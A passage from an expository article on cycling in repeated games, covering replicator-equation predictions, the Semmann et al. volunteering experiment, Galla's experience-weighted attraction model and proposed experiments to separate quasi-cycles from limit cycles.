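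Two versions of the replicator equation predict a frequency for each game from its payoffs, with no parameters to fit. The better version divides payoff differences by the average payoff. Across the 12 games, its predicted frequencies had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured ones and were between 1.0 and 2.5 times as large. The payoffs therefore explain much of why some games cycle faster than others. But these equations have no noise and predict endless cycles of constant size, so the comparison doesn't test the linear noise approximation.

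Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, studied the public goods game with an opt-out that *Learning to play public good games* later modelled. Their 280 students played in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of a group. Each of the six could contribute €1.25, take part without contributing, or stay out and receive a fixed €1.25. The program multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and shared the total among those taking part.

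For the first seven rounds, players saw fabricated decisions in which one choice was the most common. In round eight, the most common real choice tended to be the best response to the most common fabricated one: defection after cooperation, staying out after defection, and cooperation after staying out. Because the experimenters controlled what the players saw, this is good evidence that people respond to each other in the way a cycle requires.

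The remaining 50 rounds used real decisions. When the most common choice changed, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. Semmann and colleagues didn't measure the frequency of the cycles. To make the cycles visible, they aligned the groups at the round where a given choice first reached its maximum and then averaged them. A choice is bound to become less common after its maximum, so only the order in which the other two rise is informative.

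### A learning model with parameters from experiments

Experience-weighted attraction learning is the model that Camerer and Ho fitted to human play. In the form that Galla simulated in 2011, Alice's attractions change after each round as follows:

$$A_k(t)=\frac{(1-\lambda)Z(t-1)A_k(t-1)+\big[\delta+(1-\delta)I_k(t)\big]a_{k,j(t)}}{Z(t)}$$

$$Z(t)=(1-\lambda)(1-\kappa)Z(t-1)+1$$

Here j(t) is Bob's move, and $I_k(t)$ is one if Alice played action k and zero otherwise. Payoffs from actions she played count in full, and payoffs she would have received from the others count with weight δ. Z measures accumulated experience. At κ = 1, Z stays at one and attractions are running totals of past payoffs. At κ = 0, attractions are weighted averages of them.

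Galla used β = 1, κ = 0.75 and φ = 0.8, where φ = 1 − λ, so players forget 20% per round. These values roughly match experimental estimates, which he cautions depend on the game and the set-up. Z quickly settles at 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 1.25. After that, each update keeps 80% of the old attraction and adds 80% of the payoff. At δ = 1, the model is then the same as the simpler rule with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

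In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 1, Galla's simulated spectra again peaked at a nonzero frequency. For these parameters, we calculate a stable fixed point at 26% always cooperate, 28% always defect and 46% tit-for-tat. Disturbances circle this point in 20 to 23 rounds. Because the fixed point is stable, the simulated cycles are quasi-cycles.

Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 helps to explain why the cycles in Galla's simulations vanished when δ was too low. When δ is below one, playing rock raises rock's attraction relative to the others simply because the average payoff is positive, so players tend to repeat themselves. The eigenvalues at the centre become

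$$1-\lambda+\frac{\beta(1-\delta)}{3}\pm i\,\frac{\beta(1+2\delta)}{3\sqrt3}$$

As δ falls, the real part grows and the rotation slows. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the centre is stable only if δ is above about 0.4, so Camerer and Ho's typical estimate of 0.5 would be just inside the stable region. Subtracting one point from every payoff would remove this effect without otherwise changing the game. An experimenter who wants to observe quasi-cycles should therefore consider the level of payoffs as well as the differences between them.

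### What the data can't separate

None of these studies fits a learning model to one set of players and then tests its predicted power spectrum on another. The Zhejiang experiments would suit such a test. One could estimate β, λ and δ from half the groups and compare the predicted spectrum with the average spectrum of the other half.

Even a successful prediction of frequency wouldn't show whether people follow quasi-cycles or limit cycles. Cason and colleagues attribute the lasting cycles in their stable game to large steps, but noise around a stable fixed point could also produce them. Repeating the experiment with larger groups would help distinguish these explanations, as changing the batch size would for Alice and Bob. The existing recordings from the continuous versions might also help, since they contain the players' mixed strategies and could show whether the group's states form a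 cloud or a ring.

The group's cycles also don't show whether players learn from payoffs or imitate each other, but individual moves provide more evidence. Someone who loses with rock against paper would switch to paper if they copied the winner, but to scissors if they chose the move that beats paper. In the Zhejiang groups with a ≥ 2, losers switched to the move that beats their opponent's more often than they copied the winner, which favours learning. Semmann and colleagues' players saw everyone's choices and earnings, and either process could explain their cycles.

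It is also unclear how much of the noise is sampling error. Players in Cason and colleagues' experiment saw the whole group's current strategy, so they had no sampling error. They still cycled in the stable game, so randomness in their own choices, or large steps, must have been enough. Players in the Zhejiang groups saw small samples, but they may also have experimented, lost concentration or changed their minds for other reasons. To isolate sampling error, an experimenter could show players either one recent move by their opponent or the average of many, keeping everything else the same. If sampling error drives the cycles, they should be smaller when players see the average.
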